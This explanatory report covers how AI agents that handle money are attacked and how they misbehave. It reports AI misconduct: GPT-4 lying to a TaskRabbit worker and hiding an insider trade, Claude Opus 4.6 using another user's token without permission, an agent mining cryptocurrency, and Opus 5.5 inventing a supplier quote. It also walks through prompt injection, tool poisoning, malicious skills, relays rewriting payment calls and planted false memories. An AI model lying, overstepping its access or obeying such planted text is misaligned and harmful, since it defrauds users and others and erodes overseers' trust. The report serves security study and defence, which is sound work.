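Attacks on Command R+, a much weaker model, succeeded only 1% of the time. The model completed just a quarter of users' tasks when it wasn't under attack, so it probably failed at the attacker's tasks for the same reason. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, so a low attack success rate is reassuring only if the agent also completes its users' tasks well.

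Small changes in wording made a big difference. Telling GPT-4o to ignore its previous instructions worked 5.4% of the time, about a ninth as often as the message posing as the user. Using the wrong name for the model or the user in that message roughly halved its success rate. Choosing the best of four wordings for each case, a very crude form of adaptation, raised the rate to about 58%.

By 2025, developers of defences were reporting that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 1% or 2% of the time. *AutoDojo* (2026) keeps the 144 banking cases but attacks them with a generator that analyses why earlier injections failed. It also sorts the 16 banking tasks by how much the user has left open. Four are fully specified, 11 leave open a parameter, such as the amount or recipient, and one leaves open the action. Most of these tasks therefore require the agent to rely on details in what it reads.

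AgentDojo gives the attacker a goal separate from the user's task, so it doesn't test whether a model would pay a forged bill, and a model that resists all 144 attacks might still do so.

### Attackers who learn from failure

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested whether those low scores were reliable. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They examined 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden content out of a model. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work.

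In most of the attacks, a program proposed some text, tried it on the protected model, scored the result and used the score to write a better version. In the search-based attack, a language model suggested changes to the most promising texts. In another, the researchers trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its text worked. They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants.

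Two of the defences had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and a third defence had reportedly let through 2%. The search-based attack succeeded against each of them at least 95% of the time.

| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Special markers show the model which text to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | The software repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
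| MetaSecAlign | Developers train the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate classifier looks for injections | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate classifier looks for injections | 71% |
| MELON | The software runs the model again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Attackers often presented the malicious task as a step that the user's task required. Prompt Sandwiching can't do much about this, since it only reminds the model of the user's task, which the injected text appears to serve. Some of the texts that got past the classifiers read like routine office policy, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of genuine email.

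Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it took, so these percentages aren't the chance that a random malicious email will work. They gave the attacker plenty of computing power and, in the tests on classifiers, the classifier's confidence score, which a stranger wouldn't see. On a subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one person in a large group of human participants succeeded in every case. The results show that a low success rate for known attacks is very weak evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker.

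The largest public test of 2025 was a contest run by the security firm Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. Entrants attacked 22 agents in 44 scenarios and made about 1.8 million attempts. More than 60,000 attempts, or about 3%, got an agent to break its rules, in some cases by taking a financial action it wasn't allowed to take. Nearly every agent broke most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 tries. Entrants were competing for prizes and could reuse whatever had worked, so the 3% doesn't show how often attacks succeed outside the contest.

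### What developers reported in 2026

Anthropic has used Gray Swan's benchmarks to compare models on the same attacks in its system cards, the reports on a model's tests that developers publish when they release the model. The older benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, had become too easy for Claude models, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news digest. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an outside summary of Anthropic's results, reports that a single attack attempt on that benchmark succeeded against Claude Mythos Preview 0.1% of the time.

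The replacement has 28 scenarios that cover coding, tool use and control of a graphical screen, and it uses 1,130 attacks chosen because they work widely. Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan, the UK institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. All figures in the next table come from Anthropic's cards.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Agent Red Teaming | 1 | 4.7% |
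| Claude Opus 4.5 | Agent Red Teaming | 10 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Agent Red Teaming | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen control, without safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen control, without safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen control, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
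| Claude Opus 5 | Newer Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Newer Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |

The Decoder reported the figures for Opus 4.5 in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and VentureBeat reported those for Opus 4.6. Because the tests differ, the table can't show how much safer Opus 5 is than Opus 4.5. Attacks succeeded less often against Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8, and that comparison is fair because both models faced the same benchmark.

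Attack success also depends on how the agent acts on the world. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, even without safeguards. The 78.6% figure was for the same model controlling a graphical screen. Shopping or banking through ordinary websites is much closer to the second setting.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. It also reports that, in coding and computer use tests run without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. This is a separate problem, since a model can resist prompt injection well and still help a user defraud someone.

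Cheaper models may be less resistant to these attacks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (October 2026) reported that Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work, largely matched the company's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. But it was less resistant than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. Most of the remaining weakness appeared when the model controlled a graphical screen. Anthropic ran most of these tests without its additional production safeguards, so the finished product may do better.

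Anthropic helped build the benchmark on which its own models do best, so an outside comparison is useful. In May 2026, Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a leaderboard for another benchmark, listed attack success rates of 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 27.2% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures also suggest that Claude resists injection better than its main rivals, though the leaderboard gives little detail about how the test was run. The results in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 are hard to compare with those from either benchmark because, according to VentureBeat, OpenAI tested only known attacks on connectors and published a robustness score, on which higher is better.

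### Training and classifiers

Developers can train a model against injection by giving it tasks in which a web page or email contains an outsider's instruction, then adjusting the model to make it more likely to continue with the user's task and less likely to obey the outsider. OpenAI calls its work on separating trusted from untrusted instructions the Instruction Hierarchy. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) also describes automated red-teaming, in which software invents new attacks for developers to train against.

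Nasr and colleagues explain that MetaSecAlign and similar defences failed against new attacks because their developers had trained the models on attacks prepared in advance, and the models hadn't learned to handle different ones. Image recognition researchers had run into the same problem years earlier. Training made their systems meaningfully more robust only when they kept searching for attacks on the current version of the model while they trained it.

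Anthropic's browser tests suggest that the models themselves have improved. VentureBeat compared results with safeguards off and found that 50.7% of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview. Since the safeguards were off, the difference must come from the models. Greater general ability alone probably doesn't explain it, because in 2024 more capable models were often easier to hijack.

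A classifier is a separate model that reads incoming text or the agent's output and estimates how likely it is that something is wrong. If the estimate is above a threshold, the software blocks the text or stops the agent. OpenAI says it can update its monitors quickly when it discovers a new attack, without waiting to retrain the main model.

For the Opus 4.8 browser agent, turning on Anthropic's safeguards cut attackers' success rate per attempt from 31.5% to 0.5%. The safeguards reduced it much more than the change from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.8 did. They helped less for Opus 4.6 controlling a screen, where an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded more than half the time. A filter may stop nearly all of a standard set of attacks and still fail against an attacker who can keep trying.

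Classifiers also mistake harmless text for attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues added a classifier to GPT-4o in 2024, and the attack success rate fell to about 8%. But the agent completed only 21% of its users' tasks while under attack, compared with 50% without the classifier. The software aborted a task whenever the classifier flagged an injection, and there were many false alarms. Few people would keep using a payment agent that refused a third of genuine bills, even if it were secure.

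### One exposure and a hundred

An exposure is one occasion on which an agent reads an attacker's text. Suppose that each exposure succeeds with probability *p*. It then fails with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* exposures are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Success rate per exposure | 10 exposures | 100 exposures | 1,000 exposures |
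|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.2% | 2.0% | 18% | 86% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Almost 100% |

An agent could open a thousand web pages without any exposure if none of them contains an attack. An agent that reads an inbox is more exposed, because an attacker can email it every day.

An attacker who sends the forged order to 100,000 inboxes, each with an agent that follows it 0.1% of the time, can expect 100 successes. If each success brings in 2,916 euros, the expected total is 291,600 euros. Unlike the formula, this calculation doesn't assume that the exposures are independent.

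The formula can overstate the risk because real exposures are not independent. Opus 4.5's attack success rate of 4.7% for one attempt would imply 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but Anthropic's figures were 33.6% and 63%. Some scenarios are probably easy to attack and others very hard, so more attempts add little once attacks have succeeded in the easy ones. In an extreme case, every attack might succeed in one scenario out of 100 and none in the other 99. The success rate would then be 1% after one attempt and still 1% after 100, while the formula would give 63%.

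The formula can also understate the risk because it holds *p* constant, while an adaptive attacker tries to raise it. Users of the same model also face linked risks, because an attack wording that works on one agent will often work on many others. Losses that look rare and scattered in a test could therefore all occur in the same week, before the developer has blocked the new attack.

Attacks can also build on one another. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested detectors on attacks spread over many sessions, in which no single message looks dangerous. Two detectors, one that judged each session alone and one that read the full log, lost about half of their ability to find attacks when the test changed to scenarios that could be recognised only by comparing sessions. The study is small, with 54 scenarios in each set and a single family of models, and its author works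 for a security vendor. Still, it shows how a hundred exposures might form one attack, which the formula would treat as a hundred separate attempts.

### OpenAI's warning and Anthropic's zero

In December 2025, OpenAI said that prompt injection against browser agents such as Atlas might never be fully solved, according to news coverage collected in OECD's *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI*. Seven months later, Anthropic tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, and no attack succeeded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts this result with OpenAI's statement.

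Successful attacks have become much rarer since 2024 in tests of the best models, which is compatible with OpenAI's statement. OpenAI was talking about whether anyone can rule out a successful attack, and no number of failed attacks could rule one out. David C's argument that a language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data supports the same caution.

Anthropic's finding of no successful attacks in 129 scenarios is good evidence about attacks like those it tried. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be up to about 2.3% (at the usual 95% confidence level). They weren't a random sample, since Anthropic chose them, and a criminal would look for something that Anthropic had missed. In an earlier test, an attacker with 100 attempts per environment got about 1% of attacks past Opus 4.5 in the browser. Anthropic called this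 a meaningful risk and wrote that "No browser agent is immune to prompt injection".

Zenity's successful attacks on Anthropic's Claude extension became public in August 2026, after the release of Opus 5, but they don't necessarily contradict the zero success rate in Anthropic's tests. Zenity had told OpenAI about its findings in January, so it may have tested the Claude extension with a model older than Opus 5. An independent team would have to repeat the attacks on Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, with time to adapt them, to find out whether the improvement holds outside Anthropic's tests.

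## What can go wrong in the plugins and services between the model and the money?

A model that ignores every planted instruction can still lose its user's money if something it depends on is hostile or broken. A payment may depend on a plugin, the server behind it, a login procedure, a relay that carries messages to the model's provider, and a store of past conversations. Different companies often run these parts, and the user may not know that some of them exist.

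### Plugins, users and ChatGPT as one another's attackers

In *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) examined 268 plugins from OpenAI's store, and a few later ones, in June and July 2023. They read each plugin's manifest and API specification for anything an attacker could use, then installed and tried the suspicious ones in ChatGPT. They didn't launch any attacks. They counted plugins that were capable of harm, whether through malice, a bug or careless design.

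The researchers assumed that no trust existed between plugins, users and ChatGPT, and listed how each could attack the others. These attack aims matter most for accounts and money.

| Parties | Attacker's aim | Plugins capable of it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugin and user | Take over the user's computer | 2 | ChatSSHPlug asked for the password or login key to the user's server |
| Plugin and user | Take over the user's account elsewhere | 27 | Two plugins called Upskillr had the same code but different developers |
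| Plugin and user | Collect the user's data | 35 | PDF Exporter received the user's chat, login details included |
| Plugin and ChatGPT | Control the ChatGPT session | 6 | AMZPRO made ChatGPT answer only in English |
| Plugin and plugin | Take requests meant for another plugin | 12 | Lexi Shopper got requests that mentioned Amazon |
| Plugin and plugin | Take every request on a topic | 14 | Expedia got all travel requests |

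The AMZPRO plugin's description for the model contained an order to reply in English, and ChatGPT obeyed it for the whole session even though the user had only enabled the plugin and never used it. The order itself looks harmless, but it worries me that a plugin could change ChatGPT's replies without being used.

 An instruction about where to send payments would reach the model by the same path.

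In its plugin description, Expedia instructed ChatGPT to "ALWAYS" use Expedia for travel. When Iqbal and colleagues installed the plugin alongside two rival travel plugins, ChatGPT chose Expedia without asking them. In another test, they asked to shop from Tira, and ChatGPT sent the request to Jio, a third-party service that also sold from Tira's site. A plugin that captures a request this way controls which offers the user sees and may also receive the order.

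OpenAI replied that these issues posed no security risk to its platform. Iqbal and colleagues answered that the issues also put users and plugins at risk. At least one plugin maker had also told OpenAI about a problem that only OpenAI could fix, and OpenAI hadn't fixed it.

### How an attacker could link the wrong account

In March 2024, Salt Labs, the research arm of Salt Security, published three flaws in how plugins linked accounts through OAuth logins. Before a service issues an OAuth token, it usually issues a short code, which the user's browser carries to the program that wants access. Whoever redeems the code gets access to the account it stands for, so the code has to belong to the right person and go to the right program.

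One flaw was in ChatGPT itself:

1. An attacker began to install a plugin and obtained a code for it.
2. The attacker put the code in a link and sent the link to the victim.
3. When the victim clicked, ChatGPT accepted the code. It didn't check that the victim had started the installation, according to a Hacker News article reposted by Vulners.
4. ChatGPT installed the attacker's plugin in the victim's account. From then on it might forward any message the victim wrote to that plugin, as Salt Security explained.

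Another flaw was in PluginLab, a framework that many developers used to build plugins. PluginLab issued codes that represented users, but didn't properly check who was asking for them. An attacker could supply another user's ID, receive that user's code, and take over their account on the plugin without the victim clicking anything. Salt demonstrated this on AskTheCode, a plugin that answered questions about a user's GitHub repositories, so the takeover exposed the victim's private source code, as SecurityWeek reported.

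The remaining flaw affected several plugins, including Charts by Kesem AI. These plugins didn't check the address the code was sent to. According to SecurityInfoWatch, an attacker could send the victim a link containing a different address, collect the code there and use it to take over the account.

PluginLab and Kesem AI fixed their flaws, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers found multiple flaws in ChatGPT plugins*. OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in ChatGPT Plugins Exposed User Data and Accounts* (2024) also describes the reported vulnerabilities as fixed, and the researchers told TechTarget that they had seen no sign of anyone exploiting them. OpenAI was retiring plugins anyway and stopped new installations on 19 March 2024.

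Salt's demonstrations gave access to code rather than money. But a plugin linked to a payment service holds a token for that service, and someone who takes over the plugin account can do whatever the token permits. The theft doesn't involve the model, so better resistance to prompt injection wouldn't prevent it. MCP servers that use OAuth can have the same flaws, since each operator has to check its own tokens.

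### Hidden instructions in tools and skills

An MCP server sends the model a description of each tool it offers, much as a plugin's manifest did in 2023. A dishonest operator can add an instruction to the description, for example to look up a credential and include it in the next request. The security firm Invariant Labs called this *tool poisoning*, and *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) cites the firm's notice. As with AMZPRO, the model may follow the instruction without calling the tool. The operator can also change the description after users have come to trust it.

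The code behind a tool can be malicious too, and language models can write it cheaply. *MalTool* (2026) used them to produce tools that steal or misuse credentials, among other things. Each successful tool cost between about 1.3 cents with GPT-4o and 3.3 cents with Claude Opus 4.6.

A *skill* is a package of written instructions for an agent, sometimes with scripts. OpenClaw users get skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. In early 2026, anyone with an account more than a week old could publish there, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). Thieves published skills with names similar to those of popular skills, and inflated their own skills' download counts and ratings.

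*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) describes a malicious skill that posed as a tool for Yahoo Finance. The attacker wrote in its instructions that the user had to download and run an extra program for the skill to work. The agent presented this to the user as an ordinary installation step. The program came from the attacker, and the skill had no finance functions.

Many of these skills installed Atomic Stealer, malware for Apple computers. *SoK: Agentic Skills* (2026) reports that the malware took saved passwords, card numbers and the keys for more than 60 types of cryptocurrency wallet. A spending limit on the agent does not stop a thief from using a stolen key.

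Researchers' counts of malicious skills differ widely:

| Who counted | Where | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | ClawHub | 341 of 2,857 (12%) |
| Bitdefender | ClawHub, a larger scan | At least 824 of more than 10,700 (about 8%) |
| Antiy CERT | ClawHub, by 5 February 2026 | At least 1,184, from 12 accounts |
| Researchers cited in *SKILLLITE* | Several public registries | 157 of 98,380 (0.16%) |

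*ASTELD* (2026) gives the figures from Koi and Bitdefender. The much lower share in *SKILLLITE* (2026) comes from a wider search that counted only skills whose behaviour confirmed they were malicious. ClawHub was the target of an organised campaign, and a single account published 677 of the 1,184 malicious skills that Antiy found. The percentages therefore depend more on how many skills a few thieves published than on how many developers are dishonest.

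Wallets were a major target. Of 703 malicious ClawHub skills in *MalSkillBench* (2026), 247 (35%) targeted cryptocurrency, and 78% of those came from one account. The same study concludes that most of the skills were ordinary software supply-chain attacks delivered in a new form. *ASTELD* treats malicious skills as a new kind of threat, because a skill can do harm through plain-English instructions that a code scanner won't flag. Both views can be right, because the malware was old but the request to install it now came from a trusted assistant.

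Skills can leak credentials even when they aren't malicious. The security firm Snyk found that 283 of 3,984 skills (7.1%) exposed credentials in plain text in the model's context or in logs, where other tools or people might read them.

### A relay can change a correct payment

Many agents reach a model through a *relay*, also called an API router, which forwards their requests to the model's provider and returns the answers. Relays can be cheaper than contacting the provider directly, give access to many models with one key, or get around regional restrictions.

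Encryption protects a message between the agent and the relay, and again between the relay and the provider. Inside the relay the whole message is readable, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains. In the electricity example, a dishonest relay could therefore do the following:

1. The model reads the genuine bill and writes a correct tool call for 84 euros, with the electricity company's account number.
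2. The relay replaces the account number with the attacker's and leaves everything else alone.
3. The agent's software sees a well-formed call, attaches the user's credential and sends the payment.
4. The bank's confirmation returns to the model through the relay, which puts the correct account number back.
5. The model tells the user that it has paid the electricity company.

If a relay between the model and the agent's software alters a tool call, the software can't detect the change because nothing in the call proves that the model wrote it. This can happen without the model making a mistake or seeing an injection. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of tampering on AgentDojo's simulated bank with Claude Opus 4.6. It achieved the attacker's aim in 81.2% of cases, compared with 15.3% for their best baseline. They caution that the comparison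 isn't like for like, since prompt injection has to persuade the model and a relay doesn't.

Some relays already tamper with tool calls. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid relays bought from online shops and 400 free ones from public communities. They ran a coding agent through each relay in an isolated environment and executed every tool call that came back. They also let the relays see planted credentials that the researchers could monitor.

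| Behaviour | Paid relays (28) | Free relays (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Used a planted Amazon cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Took ether from a planted private key | 0 | 1 |

The stolen ether came from a decoy wallet, and the loss was under 50 dollars, according to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026). Coinspeaker wrote that it came from a researcher's "live wallet", which makes the theft sound larger than it was. The relays that altered tool calls changed commands and software packages, not bank transfers. But payment calls pass through relays in the same readable form, so altering them would be a small step.

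Two of the nine tampering relays were set up to avoid detection. One left the first 50 requests alone. The other tampered only when an agent was working on certain programming projects without asking for approval. A short test would have missed both, so the sample may contain more than nine tampering relays. Most of the sample came from cheap, largely Chinese-language markets, so the 2% rate doesn't apply to established commercial services.

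A relay run by an honest operator can also become dangerous. In March 2026, attackers released malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source relay that companies run themselves, and these versions harvested credentials and wallets, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026). Requests may also pass through several relays. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* notes that users normally configure only the first and can't see the rest.

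A provider could close the gap by signing each tool call, so that the agent's software would reject any altered version. Luo and colleagues built such a scheme, which blocked every altered response in their tests and added almost no delay. Liu and colleagues found no major provider that offered such signatures. A signature wouldn't stop a relay from copying a password or private key that passes through it, so connecting directly to the provider is safer for any agent that handles money.

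### A false record that waits for a payment

Many agents save past conversations and add relevant parts to later requests, so users don't have to repeat themselves. If an attacker inserts a false record into this memory, it can affect the agent's behavior long after the attack.

In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025), Patlan, Sheng and colleagues tested ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. Bots built with it managed more than $25 million at the time. ElizaOS kept one memory for all its users and connected services.

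1. On the chat service Discord, the attacker sent the agent a message containing a made-up exchange in the format of its own memory. The exchange showed transfers going to the attacker's address. The message ended with a harmless question about flowers.
2. The agent answered the question about flowers and saved the whole message.
3. Later, on X, another user asked the agent to send ether to someone.
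4. The software retrieved the saved history, including the false exchange, and added it to the request.
5. The agent sent the ether to the attacker's address.

The user in step 3 had done nothing unusual and had never seen the message on Discord. This transfer took place on a test network, where ether has no value. In a simpler attack that didn't use the agent's memory, the researchers got the agent to send them a small amount of real ether by asking for it in a reply on X. ElizaOS kept its private keys hidden from the model, but that didn't prevent either transfer.

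Marking outside text as untrusted data stopped the simple request on X but not the memory attack, because the false record came from the agent's own history and nothing indicated to the model that it was false.

Patlan and colleagues then built a benchmark of more than 150 cryptocurrency tasks and more than 500 attacks, and ran the multi-step tasks on four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Ordinary prompt injection hardly ever worked against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest of the four, but attacks using false memories succeeded 55.1% of the time. The researchers placed the false records directly in the memory, so this figure doesn't account for the difficulty of planting them. The models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

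ElizaOS saved the attacker's message word for word. Saving a summary instead may make it harder to plant instructions in an agent's memory. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, found that injected text stopped spreading between agents when one agent summarised what it had read before saving it.

Patlan and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on examples of false memories, which cut the attack success rate on simple tasks from 85.1% to 1.7%. They didn't test the trained model against an attacker who could adapt, and Nasr and colleagues broke several defences that had scored just as well on fixed attacks.

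### Why a sound plugin still adds risk

A plugin with no bugs or malicious code can still make an agent less safe by bringing in text that leads the model to misuse another plugin. Rehberger stole an email this way through WebPilot and Zapier, although both plugins worked as their makers intended. Iqbal and colleagues traced the problem to ChatGPT running all its plugins in the same conversation, where each plugin's output could influence how the model used the others.

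If *r* of an agent's plugins can bring in text from outsiders and *s* can spend money, there are *r* × *s* routes from outside text to a payment. The agent in the electricity example has an inbox and a payment tool, so it has one route. Adding a web search plugin makes two. Adding a shopping plugin that displays sellers' own product descriptions and can place orders makes six, because there are now three sources of text and two ways to spend. The number of routes grows this way even if neither added plugin has a flaw of its own.

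The number of routes grows faster than the number of plugins, although six routes don't mean six times the risk, because some are more dangerous than others. A reviewer who checks each plugin separately won't find problems that arise only when plugins are combined. Memory adds to the risk because a false record from a web page can remain after the user removes the plugin that fetched it.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examines the last step, when the model calls the payment tool. It audits LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for agents, which developers use to connect models to tools. All three let a developer decide which tools an agent has, but the paper warns that common defaults treat having a tool as permission to use it. With such a default, once an agent has a payment tool, the software treats a transfer suggested by another plugin's text the same as one the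 user asked for.

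## What does an agent do when told to make as much money as it can?

The losses described so far began with an attacker, a bad plugin or a false record, but an agent can also do harm while following its owner's instructions. "Make as much money as you can" is an *open-ended goal*, meaning a goal to increase something with no limit on the means and no stopping point. People gave GPT-4 this goal within weeks of its release.

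### Auto-GPT and its net worth

Auto-GPT, the open-source program that ran GPT-4 in a loop, had a sample agent called Entrepreneur-GPT. Its description gave it the sole aim of increasing its net worth, and its goals included growing a Twitter account and running several businesses. A surviving log from the time shows instructions to make every decision without the user's help and to choose simple strategies with no legal complications. The requirement to avoid legal complications was almost the only limit on the agent's methods.

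By default, the program waited after each action until the user typed "NEXT COMMAND". A continuous mode removed this step. *Auto-GPT* (2023), the project's documentation, advised against this mode because the agent might run forever or "carry out actions you would not usually authorise".

The same documentation warned that the program might do badly in complex, real business scenarios, and included a request for results from anyone who found otherwise. A full day of development could cost $20 in model fees. In a forum thread, *Welcome to AutoGPT Discussions!*, one user described trying to earn revenue in several ways, most recently with an automated trading script. The agent gathered information, wrote a trading algorithm and tested it on past prices, but always crashed before it finished. The user's other large projects ended in bugs or loops.

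That is one person's experience, but it's what one would expect from an unreliable model on a long job. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake will complete a 100-step job only about 0.6% of the time. The agent in the log could also keep only about 6,000 words in its short-term memory, so it could easily lose track of what it had already tried. Auto-GPT's results are therefore weak evidence of what a competent agent would do with the same goal.

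### Why such a goal could lead to bad means

The worry about competent agents rests on an argument that is older than language models:

1. An owner who asks for profit also cares about other things, such as keeping promises to customers and obeying the law, but rarely writes them all down.
2. A capable optimiser, meaning a system that searches for whatever action best serves its goal, gives no weight to anything the goal leaves out. If lying to a supplier raises profit and nothing penalises the lie, the optimiser lies.
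3. Money and access help with almost any goal, so the optimiser tries to get more of both than its owner had in mind.

Steve Omohundro argued for the third step in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed it under the name *instrumental convergence*. An instrumental goal is one pursued as a means to another goal. An agent that books holidays and an agent that runs a laboratory have different final goals, but both could do more with a larger budget and more passwords. An agent told to make money has a more direct reason to seek it, since money is its final goal.

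Agents can use access as a means to an end even in ordinary work. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, testers asked Anthropic's model to submit a change to a project on GitHub without giving it the necessary credentials, and it found and used another user's access token without permission. At Alibaba, an agent in training used the researchers' computers to mine cryptocurrency.

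The second step is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose an agent runs a shop and owes a customer a refund of $3.50. It can pay, or it can say that it has paid and keep the money. If it cheats, there is a 5% chance that the customer takes the matter further, which would cost the shop $40. The expected cost of cheating is

0.05 × $40 = $2.00

so cheating gains the shop $1.50 on average. An agent that considers only profit cheats. With 1,000 such customers it would be about $1,500 richer, and around 50 of them would have caused trouble.

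More generally, a pure profit-maximiser withholds a refund *r* whenever *r* is greater than *p* × *c*, where *p* is the chance of a penalty and *c* is its size. In this example, the owner could make giving the refund more profitable than withholding it by raising the chance of a penalty above 8.75% or its size above $70. But most owners want the agent to rule out fraud even when it is profitable, and the instruction "maximise profit, minus fines" doesn't require that.

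The main objection is that language models may not be optimisers of this kind. Developers train them to complete tasks, but also to be honest and to refuse to help with fraud. A model that has learned these norms may apply them even when its owner has mentioned only profit, just as a new shop manager doesn't need to be told not to steal from customers. Models also behave inconsistently over long tasks, which would be surprising if they were steadily pursuing a single quantity.

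This objection weakens the argument but does not refute it. The argument describes what an agent would do if only profit mattered to it. How much other considerations matter to a particular model depends on its training, and developers also reward models for succeeding at tasks, which may make those considerations matter less. So we need experiments to settle the question.

### Two tests of GPT-4

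Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, test whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. The testers put it in a loop where it could run code, reason in text and delegate work to copies of itself. They wanted to know whether it could use a small sum of money and an account with a model provider to make more money and set up more copies.

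OpenAI's system card reported that GPT-4 was ineffective at this. In one exercise, GPT-4 needed a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't reveal that it was, then told the worker it had a vision impairment. The researchers helped it with the practical steps, so the exercise is much stronger evidence that GPT-4 would tell a useful lie than that it could hire people on its own.

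Later that year, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, put GPT-4 in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. The model's manager wrote that the firm needed better results, but the model failed to find promising trades. A colleague then told it about an unannounced merger. The model had information showing that management disapproved of insider trading, but it bought the shares in about three quarters of runs. When the manager asked why, it usually hid the real reason.

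The model misbehaved less often when the researchers reduced the pressure. An ordinary demand for better results was enough to make it misbehave, even though nobody had told it to maximise profit at any cost. Both experiments used a model that is long out of date and put it in situations designed to bring out bad behaviour. A test in which the agent just runs a business for a long time gives it many more chances to behave well or badly on its own.

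### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by having them run businesses, put a language model in charge of a simulated vending machine in *Vending-Bench* (February 2025). The test was meant to measure whether a model stays coherent across a great many simple tasks. Models' performance often deteriorated over long runs. The paper also noted that the ability to acquire capital and manage resources could be used for harm.

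The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder and states its goal more clearly. The model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers on the internet, negotiates by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays a location fee of $2 a day. The run ends if the model misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. Suppliers may overcharge it, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

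The system prompt gives the model the primary goal of maximising profits and its bank balance, and states that it will be "judged solely" on that balance after a year. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes a blunter instruction to do "whatever it takes" to maximise the balance, and neither wording mentions honesty.

In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. They can trade and cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each one separately.

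Researchers have since built larger simulations. *AutoVend* (2026) simulates several vending sites and lists other benchmarks that simulate online stores, a cross-border shop and a supermarket. It notes that such benchmarks mainly measure how much money an agent makes, and that it is hard to tell from final outcomes alone why an agent succeeded. Andon Labs also reads the models' emails, notes and reasoning, so most of the evidence about the models' honesty comes from one company.

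Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows it made the figure up on purpose.

### Invented prices

The most common lie was a made-up quote from another supplier. Six days into one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for a can of soda. It told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, the discounted price it had asked for and failed to get. The new supplier matched the false price, which saved the business 35 cents a can.

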